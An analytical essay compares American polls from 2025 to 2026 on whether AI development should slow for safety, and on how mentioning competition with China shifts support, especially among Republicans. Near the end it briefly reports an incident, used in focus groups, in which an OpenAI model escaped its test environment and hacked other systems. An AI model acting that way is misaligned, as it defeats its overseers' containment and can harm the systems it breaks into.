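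The overall Fox result resembles the Harris one, but the age pattern is different. In the Harris poll, baby boomers were the most cautious generation, with 91% favoring slower development, compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. In the Fox poll, voters under 30 were more cautious than those aged 65 and over. Pew found that older people care most about American leadership in AI, so mentioning China may have made them less cautious. The polls also differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation. If it is right, who supports caution can change considerably even when overall support stays about the same.

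The Politico Poll of September 2026 is the exception to the pattern of majorities favoring safety. According to Politico's summary, quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk. If about half found this unacceptable, at least 13% thought AI might destroy humanity and still opposed slowing down if it meant potentially falling behind.

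| Poll | Sample | Safety option and its stated cost | Safety | Speed or opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup–SCSP, spring 2025 | 3,128 adults, probability-based panel | Keep rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Adults | Independent safety standards, even if AI develops more slowly | 86% | 9% |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | 2,123 adults, opt-in panel | Companies go slowly, even if breakthroughs are delayed | 77% | 23% |
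| Change Research, March 2025 | 2,299 registered voters, recruited online | Stricter rules, even if American companies become less competitive | Majority | – |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters, random selection from a voter file | Careful approach, no stated cost; the speed option mentioned staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Change Research, April 2026 | 2,702 registered voters, recruited online | Stricter rules, even if the lead may pass to China | Majority | – |
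| Politico, September 2026 | Americans | Slow down to reduce the risk, and potentially fall behind | Split | Split |

### Why Politico's respondents split

The date can't explain the split, because Quinnipiac published its poll in the same month. It asked what American AI companies should do about the pace of development. Given four options, 30% of respondents chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% chose to slow down. More than three-quarters chose at least a slowdown when the question didn't mention a foreign competitor.

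An unusual sample is also an unlikely explanation. Interviewing too many Republicans would probably not account for Politico's result, since 79% of Republicans chose the rules in Gallup's poll. Republicans still favored safety in September 2026. *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15 and 16, asked whether people prioritized safety or innovation, without mentioning any downside to choosing safety. Safety led by 76% to 12% overall and by 73% to 18% among Republicans.

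Politico reports that Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping a lead over other countries. The best explanation is probably a combination of wording and party, in that many Republicans want safety but a good number of them give it up when it would mean losing American leadership. Democrats care less about that leadership, so they have less reason to change their answer.

It is harder to explain why Change Research found a majority for safety when the trade-off was almost the same. Its question was about stricter rules, which voters might expect companies to cope with. Politico asked about slowing down, which makes falling behind sound more likely. The two results may also be closer than they look, because if 52% chose safety in one poll and 48% in the other, a writer could fairly call the first a majority and the second a split.

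### What an experiment could establish

The polls differ in more than the stated downside, which weakens all these comparisons. Their samples came from different populations in different months, and some offered an "unsure" option while others apparently did not. The safety options ranged from careful development by companies to stricter laws. Any of these differences could raise or lower support by several points, and nobody can separate their effects afterwards.

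An experiment avoids this by assigning the wording at random. A pollster could tell half the sample that rules would slow development, and the other half that rules would let China take the lead. If their answers differed by more than chance would explain, the difference would come from the wording. Gallup's 2025 sample would have been big enough to detect a fall from 80% to 64%. With 1,564 people in each half and the design effect of 2.8 estimated earlier, the margin of error for that fall would be about ±5 points.

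No such experiment on the cost of falling behind China seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. The closest is a poll from before mid-2024, in which the America's New Majority Project asked the same people about AI policy twice. At first, 66% preferred policies that limit rapid AI development in the U.S. and 19% preferred policies that allow it. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 50% preferred limits and 33% wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible.

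These shifts happen to be the same size as those in Gallup's question about autonomous weapons, so they would also leave 64% in favor of the rules if they applied to the trade-off question. In a before-and-after comparison, however, some people stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would make the measured effect too small. Others may assume that being asked again after hearing about China means the pollster expects a new answer, which would make the effect too large. The respondents also heard about the danger of a Chinese lead without an equally long reminder of the dangers of AI.

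In early 2026, Fathom found a drop of similar size in support for international cooperation on AI, from 47% to 34%, when cooperation required the U.S. to cede control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Mentioning a loss of American power thus seems to lower support for a proposal by roughly 15 points, though two examples are limited evidence.

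Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a randomized experiment in which they did not mention falling behind a rival. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. Each respondent saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write them, and whether they were national or international. Before choosing, respondents read about the benefits and risks of AI.

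Across the seven countries, people chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time against 44%. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim, and each such pair necessarily counts as 50%. If *x* is how often safety won when the two aims competed directly, then:

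0.43 × 0.50 + 0.57 × x ≈ 0.56, so x ≈ 0.61

In the experiment, safety therefore beat innovation by roughly 61% to 39%, a clear margin but much narrower than Gallup's 80% to 9%. The preference was stronger in the United States than in most of the other countries, so the American figure is probably higher. The main analysis also included people who had failed an attention check, and respondents who clicked without reading pulled the result toward 50%. Even so, the smaller margin suggests that Gallup's wording helped the safety side. The innovation option in the experiment was another kind of regulation, while in Gallup's question it meant reducing the rules for safety and data security.

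Political ideology made no difference to these choices. That fits the American polls in which the parties largely agree as long as the question doesn't mention a rival country.

### Eight questions from the AI Policy Institute

The AI Policy Institute presents its June 2026 survey as a test of whether support for oversight holds when the wording changes. It asked 1,007 likely voters from an opt-in panel about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support was highest for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation at all (78% to 8%). It was lowest for government testing of the most capable models for national security, with 59% in favor and 23% opposed.

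The eight items describe different policies, such as testing, formal review and government-written standards, and somebody can reasonably support one and oppose another, so the range doesn't measure the effect of wording alone. The alternative offered also mattered a great deal. In the same survey, 57% chose a ban on local data centers when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% chose the same ban when the alternative included guardrails. An option that people merely tolerate can easily beat one they dislike, which is also a reason for caution about Gallup's question.

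The institute campaigns for AI regulation and wrote the questionnaire. It says it paired most options with their strongest objection, and that the risks and costs it named were bioweapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control and slower innovation. Only slower innovation is a cost of regulation, and the others are reasons to regulate. In its own account of the debate, the institute mentions the argument that premature rules would "cede strategic ground to China", but its list leaves out that cost. The survey therefore supports Gallup's finding about slower development but doesn't show whether it holds when the cost is losing ground to China.

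The poll results weakly suggest that concern about foreign rivals can increase support for some rules. Republicans were more favorable than Democrats to national-security testing (65% to 56%) and to export controls on AI technology (72% to 61%). Someone who wants to beat China may dislike a rule that slows American companies but welcome one that keeps their technology from China.

### What has changed since 2025

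When Gallup and SCSP repeated their survey in June 2026, 68% of adults called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 60% a year earlier. Gallup reports that trust in AI had barely changed and that optimism about its effects on the economy, productivity and jobs had declined. Gallup's summary includes no new result for the trade-off question, so there is no direct way to tell whether the 80% has changed. The fall in optimism should have made slower development seem even less of a sacrifice, since people who expect fewer benefits from AI have less to lose by waiting.

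The six-point difference between Gallup's 80% and Quinnipiac's 86% isn't a trend. Quinnipiac asked people to support or oppose a single proposal, which allows them simply to agree, and it called the standards "independent", a popular word in polls about AI. Concern did remain high in 2026, when 73% of Quinnipiac's respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

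Opinion about the speed of AI looks stable during 2026. In February, 63% of adults said AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% said too slowly, according to the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% thought it was developing too fast, as reported in Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). People can give this answer without giving anything up, so it is weak evidence of how they would choose if slowing down helped China.

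### Would these views survive a political campaign?

A large majority in a poll may consist of people who have barely thought about the question. In summer 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tried to get more considered answers by giving 1,202 adults from opt-in panels a briefing, then five arguments for and five against a proposal. The proposal would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, for example on loans or medical coverage, to pass government-approved tests before general use.

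The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 60% of respondents found it convincing that so much caution would hurt innovation, and 69% that federal officials could build their own bias into the tests. Yet 79% favored the testing proposal in the end, as did 84% of Republicans. At least 39% therefore found the innovation argument convincing and still favored testing, so support for testing seems to hold even when people have heard the case against it.

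However, none of the five opposing arguments mentioned China. The survey also didn't ask people to vote before presenting the arguments, so it can't show how many changed their minds. Unlike a real campaign, it gave each side five arguments.

The consulting firm Engagious tested campaign messages in July and August 2026, in focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that participants disbelieved many claims in a script about AI's benefits, such as rapid improvements in health and food production. Some conservative men raised a more serious objection. They worried that nothing would make China regulate itself if the United States did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement.

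An agreement between the US and China to limit AI would remove the trade-off if both countries kept to it. But in the America's New Majority Project poll, 74% of Americans, and 82% of Republicans, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with one. A campaign against safety rules could therefore use this distrust to attack the solution that worried conservatives prefer.

Opinion can also move toward safety. Warnings from AI company leaders did not persuade the conservatives in Engagious's first focus groups that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the second round, the firm instead described a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and participants found catastrophic risks much more plausible. Focus groups are small and not representative, and Engagious was looking for a message that would work for supporters of regulation. Still, warnings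 about China are probably not the only messages that can change people's minds.

Voters have not yet settled on which party they trust on AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) shows Democrats ahead on the issue by 42% to 29% among registered voters in September 2026. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll that month gave Republicans a small edge. In Quinnipiac's poll, 29% named neither party on AI, more than on any of the other six issues, although 71% preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails.

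Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works with the Annenberg Public Policy Center, thinks "the public is waiting to see what politicians will do". People often adopt their party's position on an issue once its leaders take a clear one. Trump has already argued that America could lose its lead because of regulation, and his voters stood out in Politico's poll for prioritizing that lead. Republican support for safety rules is therefore the most likely to shrink if competition with China becomes the main argument against them.
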